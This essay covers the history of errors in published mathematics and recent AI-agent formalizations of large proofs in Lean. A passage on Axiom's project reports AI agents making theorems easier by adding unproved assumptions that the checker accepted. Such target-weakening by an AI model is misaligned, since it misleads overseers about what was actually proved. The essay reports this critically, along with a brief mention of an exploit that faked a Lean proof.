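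Avoiding a theorem protects people who have heard the rumors, but a newcomer could still find the paper in a library and rely on it. In 2005, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* said that either Simpson's paper or Kapranov and Voevodsky's contained an error. Voevodsky's publication list now carries a warning that the main theorem of his paper with Kapranov is false.

Even after Voevodsky conceded the error, mathematicians took years to find the faulty step. Henry (2017), in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category*, wrote that most people seemed to accept Simpson's result but that it was still unclear where the mistake was. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4 in Voevodsky's paper, 29 years after that paper came out.

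In that sentence, Kapranov and Voevodsky asserted that if two diagrams represent the same deformation in the strict structure, a series of elementary moves always leads from one to the other. Hadzihasanovic's counterexample uses the sphere again, and its two diagrams are the two ways of sliding a past b. Both count as doing nothing in the strict structure, but no series of moves connects them. Hadzihasanovic also proved a version of the main result of the paper's first half, so the fatal mistake was only in the second half.

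Part of the problem was that the paper left out details. It is 18 pages long, and Kapranov and Voevodsky left several proofs to the reader or called them obvious. They also omitted the exact definitions of their diagrams as cumbersome, adding that "these subtleties will not play any essential role". In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture*, Henry (2018) concluded that their main problem was underestimating how complicated such diagrams can be.

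Their method was still useful. Simpson suspected that it proved a different theorem, in which the rules for combining things are strict but motionless elements like e are weak. Henry proved a version of that theorem in 2018.

### Why most uses survive

Homological algebra, which much of modern geometry uses, has a similar case. Mathematicians often build an object as the limit of an infinite sequence of approximations, and an error term called lim¹ measures one way this can go wrong. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem that this term is zero for a common type of sequence. The theorem covered every abelian category (a setting where one can add and subtract maps as with ordinary groups) in which infinite products behave well. Many people used it. In 2002 Amnon Neeman published a counterexample, with an appendix by Deligne.

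Neeman had to construct strange new categories to find a case where the theorem fails. In 2006, Roos proved that the theorem holds if the category also has a set of generators, a limited collection of objects sufficient to distinguish any two different maps. Most categories that mathematicians use in practice have such a set, so most uses of the theorem were still valid.

The mathematician David Bessis has argued that mathematics can withstand errors like this because mathematicians rely on their intuitive understanding of the objects as well as on the written proof. When a proof breaks, they can usually use that understanding to repair it. His argument fits the lemma in "Cohomological Theory", which Voevodsky was able to replace. It fits the ∞-groupoids paper less well, since Voevodsky went on believing a false theorem for more than twenty years.

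Another, simpler reason may be that people mostly apply a general theorem to ordinary examples, while a counterexample often needs an unusual one, such as Neeman's categories or the degrees divisible by 8 in Grunwald's theorem. A user can then avoid the error without understanding why. But the counterexample to Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem is the sphere, which is very ordinary, so their theorem probably did little harm because people stopped using it.

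### Univalent foundations

Voevodsky did not want to depend on luck or on Deligne to catch his mistakes. Around 2000 he was working on objects he called 2-theories, which required large three-dimensional diagrams in place of ordinary formulas. He could have written out the arguments in full, but the text would have been almost unreadable, and he wondered who would find the errors in it if mistakes in much simpler arguments took years to surface. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, a summary of one of his talks, reports his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification. He largely gave up curiosity-driven research and looked for a way to have computers do the checking. He told Quanta Magazine (2015) that as mathematics grows larger and more complex, "there is a danger of an accumulation of mistakes".

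*The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky* (Grayson, 2018) reproduces an email from September 2002 in which Voevodsky asked whether anyone was working on a computer language for storing and checking mathematics. Proof assistants had existed since the 1960s, but he could not find one he considered practical, and most mathematicians he spoke to thought the idea hopeless. He later named Thomas Hales and Carlos Simpson, whose counterexample he still rejected in 2002, among the few who persisted.

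Voevodsky decided that the existing foundations were part of the obstacle. In principle, mathematicians can translate everything they do into statements about sets, but for objects like his 2-theories the translation is too indirect to use every day. From 2005 he developed an alternative, univalent foundations, based on the formal language behind the proof assistant Coq. The basic objects of univalent foundations are homotopy types. Voevodsky used them to describe the rest of mathematics, reversing Grothendieck's idea of describing homotopy types with algebra.

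The simplest types are propositions, and any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. Sets are the next level, and two elements of a set are either equal or not. At the level above sets, two things can be equal in more than one way. Grayson's example is the type of all triangles with unlabeled corners. An equilateral triangle matches itself in six ways, counting rotations and reflections, and the type records all six. Simpson had used a sphere to show what goes wrong if a structure discards this information.

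The central principle is the univalence axiom:

(X = Y) ≅ (X ≅ Y)

Under univalence, showing that two types are equal amounts to giving an equivalence between them, which is a way of matching them perfectly. Mathematicians already treat perfectly matching structures as the same, but in set theory they have to justify this each time. With univalence, anything they prove about one type automatically carries over to any equivalent type.

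The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations and the Large-Scale Formalization of Mathematics* describes a special year (2012–13) in which 32 researchers worked on developing the system. By 2014 Voevodsky was doing his own mathematics in a proof assistant and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes. A proof assistant would not have accepted the disputed sentence in Lemma 3.4 of his paper with Kapranov, because no valid proof of it exists. But formalizing the rest of the paper would have been an enormous task in 1991.

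### The first large formalizations

Other researchers had meanwhile begun to formalize long and famous proofs. None of the four best-known projects used the univalence axiom, and all four confirmed the theorem. This is weak evidence about ordinary papers, because experts had already examined these proofs unusually closely, whereas nobody had thought to doubt the lemma in "Cohomological Theory".

The first project concerned the four-color theorem. Appel and Haken's proof relied on a computer to check far more cases than a person could, and many mathematicians distrusted it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof in Coq that covered both the mathematics and the computation. Gonthier followed a simpler proof from the 1990s and found no serious error in it.

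Gonthier then led a team that formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem, which states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. A solvable group is one that can be built up from commutative groups. The original 1963 proof fills about 255 pages. Few people thought it was wrong, but many doubted that a proof assistant could check one that long. The team finished in 2012, after six years, and found only minor mistakes in the books it followed.

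In 1998 Hales announced a proof, partly written with Samuel Ferguson, of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with a lot of computer code. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Because they could not, Hales started a project to formalize the proof, which his team completed in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. During the project, he and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original, all repairable.

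In December 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He considered it one of his most important results, but he had small doubts about the proof and thought that perhaps nobody else had dared to read the details. He expected other people to use the theorem without reading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed, much as one had in "Cohomological Theory". A group led by Johan Commelin set out to verify the theorem in Lean and called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Within about six months they had verified the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022. They found only small slips and simplified part of the proof.

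## The classification of finite simple groups

The Feit–Thompson theorem, which took Gonthier's team six years to formalize, is an early step in the classification of finite simple groups. The full proof of the classification, nicknamed the Enormous Theorem, is far longer and took about 100 mathematicians decades. Other fields relied on it for more than twenty years while one of its cases had no complete proof. In October 2026, AI agents finished checking the whole proof in Lean, and the errors they found give a rough measure of how reliable a large mathematical literature is.

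### The list and why its proof is so long

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives a simple example of a group, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is one of these:

- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
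- an alternating group, which contains half of the ways to rearrange five or more symbols
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, built roughly from matrices over finite number systems
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

Much of the difficulty is in proving that nothing is missing from the list. Testa (2026) explained the strategy in lectures at Tsinghua University. Suppose some simple groups are missing, and let G be the smallest. Every smaller group inside G is then made of pieces from the list. By the Feit–Thompson theorem, G has an even number of elements, so it contains an involution, a transformation that undoes itself when applied a second time. Group theorists study the involution's centralizer, which is everything in G that commutes with it. The centralizer is smaller than G, so its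 pieces are known, and the aim is to use them to prove that G is on the list after all.

Centralizers come in many forms, and different forms need different arguments. The original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, by Axiom's count. Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages.

### Theorems that depend on it

Mathematicians can often prove something about all finite groups by reducing the question to simple groups and then going through the complete list of them. *The optimal exponent in the Babai-Goodman-Pyber theorem* (2026), for example, reduces its problem to an inequality and proves that inequality for every noncyclic simple group. If a group were missing from the list, the proof would skip a case.

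Schreier's conjecture, from the 1920s, is roughly that the symmetries of a finite simple group that don't come from its own elements form a solvable group. The only known proof is to check every group on the classification's list.

Number theorists relied on the classification before its proof was finished. In 1981 Burton Fein, William Kantor and Murray Schacher used it to prove a theorem about the noncommutative number systems that Brauer, Hasse and Noether had described. They needed the fact that if a finite group of permutations acts on at least two objects and can carry any object to any other, it contains an element that moves every object and whose order is a power of a prime. Nobody has found a proof of this fact that avoids the classification.

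Computer scientists use the classification too. László Babai's 2015 algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure originally relied on it, but László Pyber soon published an analysis that avoids it. Group theorists often state when a result uses the classification, which makes it easier to see which results would benefit from a proof that avoids it, as Pyber's does.

### The quasithin case

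Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for the proof in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. In December 1985 he presented the theorem to the public in "The Enormous Theorem," an article in *Scientific American*.

One case, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. These are, roughly, groups that resemble small groups of Lie type over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason wrote a manuscript of about 800 pages on this case but never completed or published it. Specialists nevertheless treated the case as done. Jean-Pierre Serre, interviewed when he won the Abel Prize in 2003, recalled asking them about it. They mentioned the incomplete manuscript and told him the case wasn't a gap, only something that nobody had written up, but he could not see the difference.

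Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors to the classification, wrote in 2004 that ten years earlier he had often called it a theorem although he knew that, formally, it was not one.

A careful reader could have found the mistake in Grunwald's published proof, but outsiders who used the classification could not check Mason's unpublished argument and had to trust the specialists. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker) includes trust and consensus among the themes of the proof's history. Strictly speaking, every theorem that used the full classification between 1983 and 2004 was conditional, but few authors presented theirs that way.

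Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on a new proof of the quasithin case instead of finishing Mason's. Their 1,221-page proof appeared in 2004. They found no new simple group, so the theorems that relied on the classification did not have to change.

A smaller omission came from a miscalculation. Simple groups can have larger versions called covers, and a number called the Schur multiplier limits how many there are. In 1966 Nicholas Burgoyne and Paul Fong gave this number as 3 for the sporadic group M22. They corrected it to 6 in 1968, and in 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that it is 12. Because of the wrong value, the classification had left out a case involving covers of M22, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied in 2008.

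Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons had meanwhile begun a second-generation proof to fix a different problem. The original was scattered over hundreds of articles with different notation, and few people understood how they fit together. The new version is a single series of books, which its authors expected to run to about 5,000 pages. It was only partly complete when *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described it. The books also contain mistakes, and *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues) thanks 18 people by name for finding some of them.

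### Checking every line

In November 2024, a participant in an online discussion among Lean users thought it would be hopeless to get people to formalize a proof this long and suggested it as a challenge for AI (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

A team led from Tsinghua University made the first large attempt, with a system called FormaTheoria. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that between January and August 2026 the system formalized four early theorems of the classification, using 1,037 pages from 15 books and papers. The longest chain of dependencies had 458 levels. The system found wrong symbols and subscripts, a long-standing omission, and two standard sources with conflicting definitions.

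Axiom Math, an AI company, then formalized the whole first-generation proof in 24 days. Its staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and dozens of agents claimed tasks from a shared list. An agent that needed a theorem nobody had formalized yet could pass the work of formalizing it to another agent. The result is about 43.1 million lines of Lean, of which about 1.2 million came from an earlier project. Lean's kernel checked every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statements match the intended mathematical ones.

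The agents made a compounding error of their own early on. 凤凰网's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes how agents repeatedly made a theorem easier by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs because a conditional result can be valid. The agents then built more code on them, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. Even a correct change to one basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that depended on it, so the engineers had to build a shared store of checked results to keep up.

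### What the agents found in the old papers

虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the agents logged hundreds of anomalies. Axiom says most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. It counts 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that it had to resolve. 虎嗅网 calls all 34 major logical problems, but 凤凰网 says they include some slips and missing conditions.

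Missing hypotheses are usually easy to repair by adding the condition and checking that it holds in every argument that uses the result. Some repairs are harder, as two examples show.

The first error was in Aschbacher and Smith's 1,221-page work on quasithin groups, which closed the most famous gap in the classification. One lemma, which had been in print for 22 years, wrongly stated that two quantities are equal. The agents found a counterexample in SL₂(5), a group with only 120 elements, where one quantity is 1 but would have to be 2 for the lemma to hold. Replacing the equality with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

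The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Gilman and Solomon (1979), in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components*, presented their paper as "one link in a chain of results" that would prove it. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definition. A normal subgroup is a part that one can divide a group by, and O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. If t is an involution and C(t) its centralizer, G is unbalanced when

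O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G)

for at least one t. The theorem describes what such groups can look like, and the classification uses it to show that nothing is missing from the list.

Axiom's agents started from a proof that John Walter published in 1986. At one step, Walter took a group from a certain family, applied an operation that uses centralizers, and assumed that the resulting simple group belongs to the same family. The agents found that PSL₂(49), which comes from matrices over a number system with 49 elements, leads to PSL₂(7), which Walter's family excludes.

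The Unbalanced Group Theorem itself was true. Axiom could have borrowed the second-generation proof, but that would have added a huge number of dependencies. It consulted Lyons and Solomon instead, and a theory that Solomon published in 1976 suggested another route. The agents then completed the argument by proving a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops". After the project finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that doesn't need the new theorem.

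### How often are published proofs wrong?

Most estimates come from small or informal samples. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, whose theorem still seems to hold. In some of the others, theorems as stated have counterexamples. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

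| Evidence | What people checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Boas's remark, at second hand | papers under review | about half of the proofs wrong |
| Nautilus on Voevodsky | about 60 papers by one author | 2 with errors |
| Castillo-Ramirez | a few dozen papers | 5 with mistakes |
| Axiom | more than 500 articles | 34 noteworthy deviations |

Axiom's figure amounts to one noteworthy deviation per 440 pages. If each was in a different article, just under 7% of 500 articles had one. The number of works is uncertain, though. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), counts 715 papers and books in total, but only 139 in the plan the agents started from. Depending on which number is right, the share of works with a noteworthy deviation could be from 5% to 24%. If minor mistakes are included, hundreds of anomalies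 in a literature of this size could bring the share close to Boas's half.

These papers probably contain more errors than Axiom counted. Formalization tests only the statements a project needs, and an agent that finds its own proof of a lemma may never notice that the published proof fails.

At an error rate of 7% per article, the chance that 500 articles contain no noteworthy error is far below one in a trillion, which is consistent with Aschbacher's remark that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes. The classification is nevertheless true. The simple formula overestimates the risk here, as it did in the Grunwald episode, because Axiom was able to repair or get around all 34 errors. The false statements were in the supporting arguments, and the main theorems still hold. On a smaller scale, *Corrigendum to "Transitive permutation groups with trivial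 four point stabilizers"* (2026) replaces a lemma and confirms that the original paper's main theorem on simple groups is correct.

The classification was unusually well protected against errors, so other fields can't be assumed to be as robust. Many of the mathematicians who proved it knew each other's work, and some spent decades rewriting the proof. Group theorists can test a doubtful lemma on small examples like SL₂(5), and mathematicians in other fields have used the list constantly for forty years, so a missing group had many chances to cause a visible contradiction. When Walter's argument failed, Axiom could still ask two of the people who had worked on the original proof. The Italian geometers had less protection, and several of Severi's theorems were false.

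Like the theorems in the earlier formalization projects, this one was famous and widely believed, so it was always likely to survive. Formalizing ordinary papers picked at random, including uncited ones, would give a better estimate.

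## Fermat's Last Theorem in a proof assistant

Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem when two projects set out to formalize it in Lean. The first, led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, came across a mistake from 1965 in work that much of modern number theory uses. In the second, AI agents formalized the whole proof in eleven days in August 2026, two months before Axiom's agents began work on the classification. The agents in the second project made mistakes throughout, and a published timeline shows what happened to some of those mistakes.

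### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 to have a proof of the theorem. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the second project, Andrew Wiles presented one in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. The repair took about a year, and Richard Taylor, who had been a student of Wiles's, joined the effort partway through. Wiles had almost given up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work. The corrected proof came out in 1995.

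The proof starts by supposing that a counterexample exists. Its numbers define a cubic equation whose solutions form an elliptic curve. Wiles proved that this curve corresponds to a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then replaces that form with one from a much smaller collection. That collection is empty, so the counterexample cannot exist. Ribet's theorem applies only if the curve meets a certain condition. That condition follows from work by Barry Mazur, who wrote the 1994 letter about false theorems.

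Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, puts the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. He calls the theorem useless because it has no applications. No other results depend on it, so a mistake in the last few steps of the proof would not affect other results. A mistake in an earlier step could do much more damage, since number theorists use the same tools for many other things.

### A mistake from 1965

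Buzzard has a five-year grant from the EPSRC, a British research funder. He planned to show in Lean that the theorem follows from results known by the 1980s. The theorem would then be proved conditionally, because those results would stay unproved in Lean for the time being. He did not promise to formalize the whole proof. He wanted to test Lean and formalize some modern number theory in it. He also partly wanted to check the proof, though he told his audience not to take that reason too seriously.

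One of the tools that Wiles and his collaborators used is crystalline cohomology, and it depends on an idea called divided powers. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean*, explain why geometers needed it. In calculus, integrating Tⁿ gives Tⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). Number theorists often work in number systems where they can't divide by every whole number, so this formula breaks down. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck suggested working with the expressions Tⁿ/n! instead, where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. Write T_n for this expression and treat it as a single symbol. Integrating T_n gives T_(n+1), with no division at all. The symbols multiply by the rule

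T_m × T_n = (m + n)! / (m! × n!) × T_(m+n)

and the fraction in this rule is always a whole number. Pierre Berthelot followed the suggestion when he developed crystalline cohomology.

Berthelot needed divided powers for much more general objects than a single variable T. Norbert Roby had published the construction, a hard theorem, in 1965. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández set out to formalize this theory at Buzzard's suggestion, and the work exposed a faulty argument in Roby's construction. Buzzard described the mistake in a December 2024 blog post, "Fermat's Last Theorem: how it's going", 59 years after it was published. Anyone who relied on Roby for the construction no longer had support for crystalline cohomology or for anything that used it, including part of Wiles's proof.

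The error did not invalidate any theorem. In *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025), the same two mathematicians point out that Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a different proof, which avoids the problem, in their 1978 book on crystalline cohomology. As with Poincaré's work on surfaces, a repair was in print long before anyone noticed the error.

The paper also helps explain why the mistake lasted so long and did so little harm. Mathematicians often describe an object by what it must do, so that any two objects fitting the description are essentially the same. Once someone has shown that such an object exists, others can use it without knowing how it was built. Number theorists mostly treat Roby's object this way, so few had reason to reread his construction. For the same reason, replacing it with another construction changed nothing in their work.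 The statement they relied on was true all along, unlike Grunwald's theorem.

Lean does not allow black boxes of this kind. Berthelot and Ogus summarize the constructions in 15 pages, but the full details take more than 100. By December 2025, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had written about 10,500 lines of Lean for this part of the theory, and the hardest step was still unfinished.

### One card per theorem

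In early August 2026, a small team at Anthropic gave the entire proof, including everything from before the 1980s, to agents running its AI model Claude. Earlier attempts had failed. The agents did well at first, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively.

The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had designed with his group at Columbia University and other collaborators. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe how it stores a proof as a shared dependency graph with one entry, or card, for each statement. Together with Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, which contains the timeline, their paper shows how a theorem made its way through the system:

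1. An agent writes a statement in Lean and posts it as a card with no proof. Nobody can edit the card afterward, though an agent can post a corrected one.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written before anyone works on it.
3. An agent writes a proof. The proof may use other cards, even ones that nobody has proved yet.
4. Lean checks the proof, taking the statements of those other cards as given. If any step fails, the platform rejects the whole proof.
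5. When every card that a proof uses has itself been proved, the platform marks the card above them as proved too.

A result is conditional if its proof uses an unproved card. Axiom's agents later had problems with such results. On Prove2Me, the Anthropic team fixed the final statement in advance, and any unproved assumption in its proof appeared as an open card. The theorem could not count as proved while any open card remained.

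The graph also made it easy to change plans. On day 7 the agents changed the part of the graph under the final theorem so that it relied on different cards. The number of proved theorems in that part dropped, but the old cards and their proofs stayed on the platform. At the end the platform held about 30,300 proved theorems. The final proof uses 29,511 of them, so less than 3% were left over.

Those 29,511 theorems come with about 533,000 smaller lemmas and fill about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Otherwise they offered encouragement and occasional remarks about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

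It is less clear how much the platform contributed to the success. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, blames the earlier failures on the lack of a shared dependency graph, and Anthropic also credits the switch to the platform. Neither reports a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models in their own, smaller projects.

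### Mistakes along the way

At 2:48 a.m. on day 3, Claude was working on a step about modular functions, which one can write as infinite series in a variable q. Its plan relied on the claim that the coefficients in each of these series have bounded denominators, meaning that the denominators never grow past some limit. Another agent objected, and a short calculation shows why. The most basic modular function, j, begins with the term 1/q. Keep only that term, pick a prime p, and look at the function 1/(pj + 1):

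1/(p/q + 1) = q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − ...

The denominators are p, p², p³ and so on without limit, and including the rest of j does not change this. Claude agreed and dropped the approach, noting that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true. The mistake wasted some planning, but nothing depended on the claim yet because nobody had proved it.

If the other agent had missed the problem, the agents could have lost much more time. Lean would have rejected every attempt to prove the claim, but a rejection doesn't show whether the statement is false or the proof needs more work. Some agents might have kept trying to prove it while others wrote proofs that used it as an open card. Those proofs would have been valid but useless, because the claim they relied on was false.

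Something similar happened in a smaller Prove2Me project to formalize a theorem about high-dimensional cubes. Chen and colleagues report that one agent posted a proof that relied on an unproved lemma. A second agent then proved in Lean that the lemma was false. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma was enough to finish that part of the proof.

The Fermat timeline records three more false statements. On day 9 an agent found that one was false as written, and within three hours the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch it belonged to. On the morning of day 11, Claude reported that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that Claude had argued only in general terms. Nobody had begun a proof that used the lemma.

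The last one came up about an hour and a half before the end of the run. Claude had approved another false lemma, this time by cancelling r from r × f = r × g to conclude that f = g. This can fail even on a clock face, where 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 both give 6 o'clock. Another agent objected, and Claude rechecked its reasoning and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, it had made nearly the same slip in its own work and caught it. Two slips are weak evidence, but copies of one model could easily share a weakness like this, which would make their errors correlated.

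The agents were also bad at estimating how long things would take. One estimated a few days for a lemma, although its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. Another step that an agent had estimated would take "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes. These errors affected what the agents worked on next but could not make the proof wrong.

Anthropic didn't publish the full record of the run. The timeline consists of excerpts chosen mostly by Claude, and the company has not independently verified the mathematics in them. It shows how some mistakes were found, but it can't be used to calculate a per-step error rate.

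### Why the proof could be so long

If each of n steps has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − e)^n, which should be close to zero for a chain of 29,511 steps. The agents would need an error rate of about one theorem in 43,000 to have an even chance of getting every theorem right. The timeline alone includes several false statements, two of which had passed a review.

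The formula assumes that a wrong step stays in the chain. On Prove2Me, Lean rejects a wrong proof when an agent submits it, and an agent has to try again. If each attempt fails with probability e, a step takes 1/(1 − e) attempts on average, and the whole chain takes

n / (1 − e)

attempts. The table compares the two situations for an error rate of 1%.

| Steps | Chance of no errors, without a checker | Average attempts, if a checker rejects every wrong step |
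|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1,010 |
| 29,511 | about 1 in 10^129 | 29,809 |

Without a checker, each additional step multiplies the chance of success by a number below 1, whereas with a checker it only adds a little work. Even if half of all attempts failed, the agents would need about 59,000 attempts, twice as many as if they never made a mistake. The error rate therefore determines how much work the proof takes but has almost no effect on whether the finished proof is right.

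The second calculation also assumes that every step can be proved, but an agent could try forever to prove a false statement. The reviews in step 2 were therefore useful even though they were unreliable, because they saved time by removing bad statements early. Lean prevented the ones they missed from becoming proved theorems. On a platform like this, the gap in Wiles's 1993 proof would have been an open card, and nobody could have announced the theorem as proved until someone closed it.

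The calculation also assumes that the checker is correct. Lean's kernel checked all 29,511 theorems, so a bug in it could in principle have let mistakes through anywhere in the proof.

### From "Proved" to proved

The platform marked the theorem proved at 10 p.m. on August 17. Twenty-five minutes later, Claude told the people following the project that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

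Prove2Me checks each card separately, so it can miss problems that appear only when the cards are combined, such as circular reasoning. If two cards each use the other in their proofs, Lean accepts both proofs, but neither statement has been proved. The next morning the team recompiled every card outside the platform, and a day later it built all of them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the files depend on each other in a circle, if any proof is missing, or if the theorem relies on anything beyond the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses.

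The team then ran two checking tools that other people had written. The first, comparator, confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the one in a short reference file and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. The second, nanoda, is a separate version of the kernel written from scratch in another programming language, and it also accepted everything. A false step could have passed only if a bug affected both kernels in the same way.

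Such bugs are a realistic concern. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short Lean file that appeared to prove the theorem by exploiting a flaw in the software. Listing the file's axioms gave it away, because it used a fourth one that required trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. (Whether a formal statement expresses what people think it does is a separate question, but it was an easy one here, since Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers and takes one line.)

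### Buzzard's assessment

Four months before the run, Buzzard doubted that AI could do this soon. He wrote in his April slides that he "cannot really see a path towards formalizing all of it by 2029". He thought the main obstacle was that the proof needs complicated definitions that Mathlib lacked. When he asked an AI to write one of them in Lean, its first two attempts were wrong and its third was nearly right. He challenged the companies working on automatic formalization to tackle Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977. On day 5 of the run, Claude's agents proved the case of the theorem that they needed.

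The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard first heard of the proof in an email from a stranger, whom he assumed was a crank. He then compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. He had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The roughly 100 lines it found defined a harmless shortcut. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

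Buzzard thinks the result changes almost nothing mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof, and he says the formal version "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". He explained in *FLT*, on his blog Xena, that Claude's agents had followed a 1995 account of the original argument instead of the modern proof he is formalizing. He was much more impressed that agents could work through thousands of pages of mathematics in eleven days. If that is possible, he expects people to start formalizing new research as they produce it. He also told Anthropic that the same methods would help in "rooting out errors in the current mathematical corpus".

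The cost is uncertain. The agents produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text), which The Next Web estimates would cost $300,000, by comparison with a similar public model. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. He still has to add basic number theory to Mathlib and write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, as he promised, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce such a guide.

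Buzzard told Anthropic that formal proofs written by AI are now "robust enough to be built upon". The proof shows that one AI-written layer can support another, but other researchers would have to use it carefully. Claude, which Anthropic asked to assess the work, pointed out that the theorems labeled "Mazur", "Ribet" and "Wiles" are restricted versions, proved only as far as this argument needs. Lean would reject a formal proof that applied them more widely, but an author who cited them by name in an ordinary paper would get no warning. The code is also hard to maintain. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

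## The Riemann hypothesis proof and what a proof checker leaves to people

Experts had trusted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades when Anthropic's agents formalized it. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of Lean code, with no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody could have read it in that time.

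### The hypothesis and the code

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend this function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called its trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros matter because their positions determine how large the error can be in a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number.

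Alpöge's code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of those files contained comments. Jay estimates that the code would fill about 250,000 pages of ordinary mathematical writing, which would take more than 13 years to read at 50 pages a day. Most of the code builds tools, including established theories that Mathlib lacked, and only 6.6% is the final argument. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics.

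### Comparing the statement

Mathlib already contained the hypothesis as a single line of Lean, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose how to state it. In ordinary notation, the line is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ..., and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

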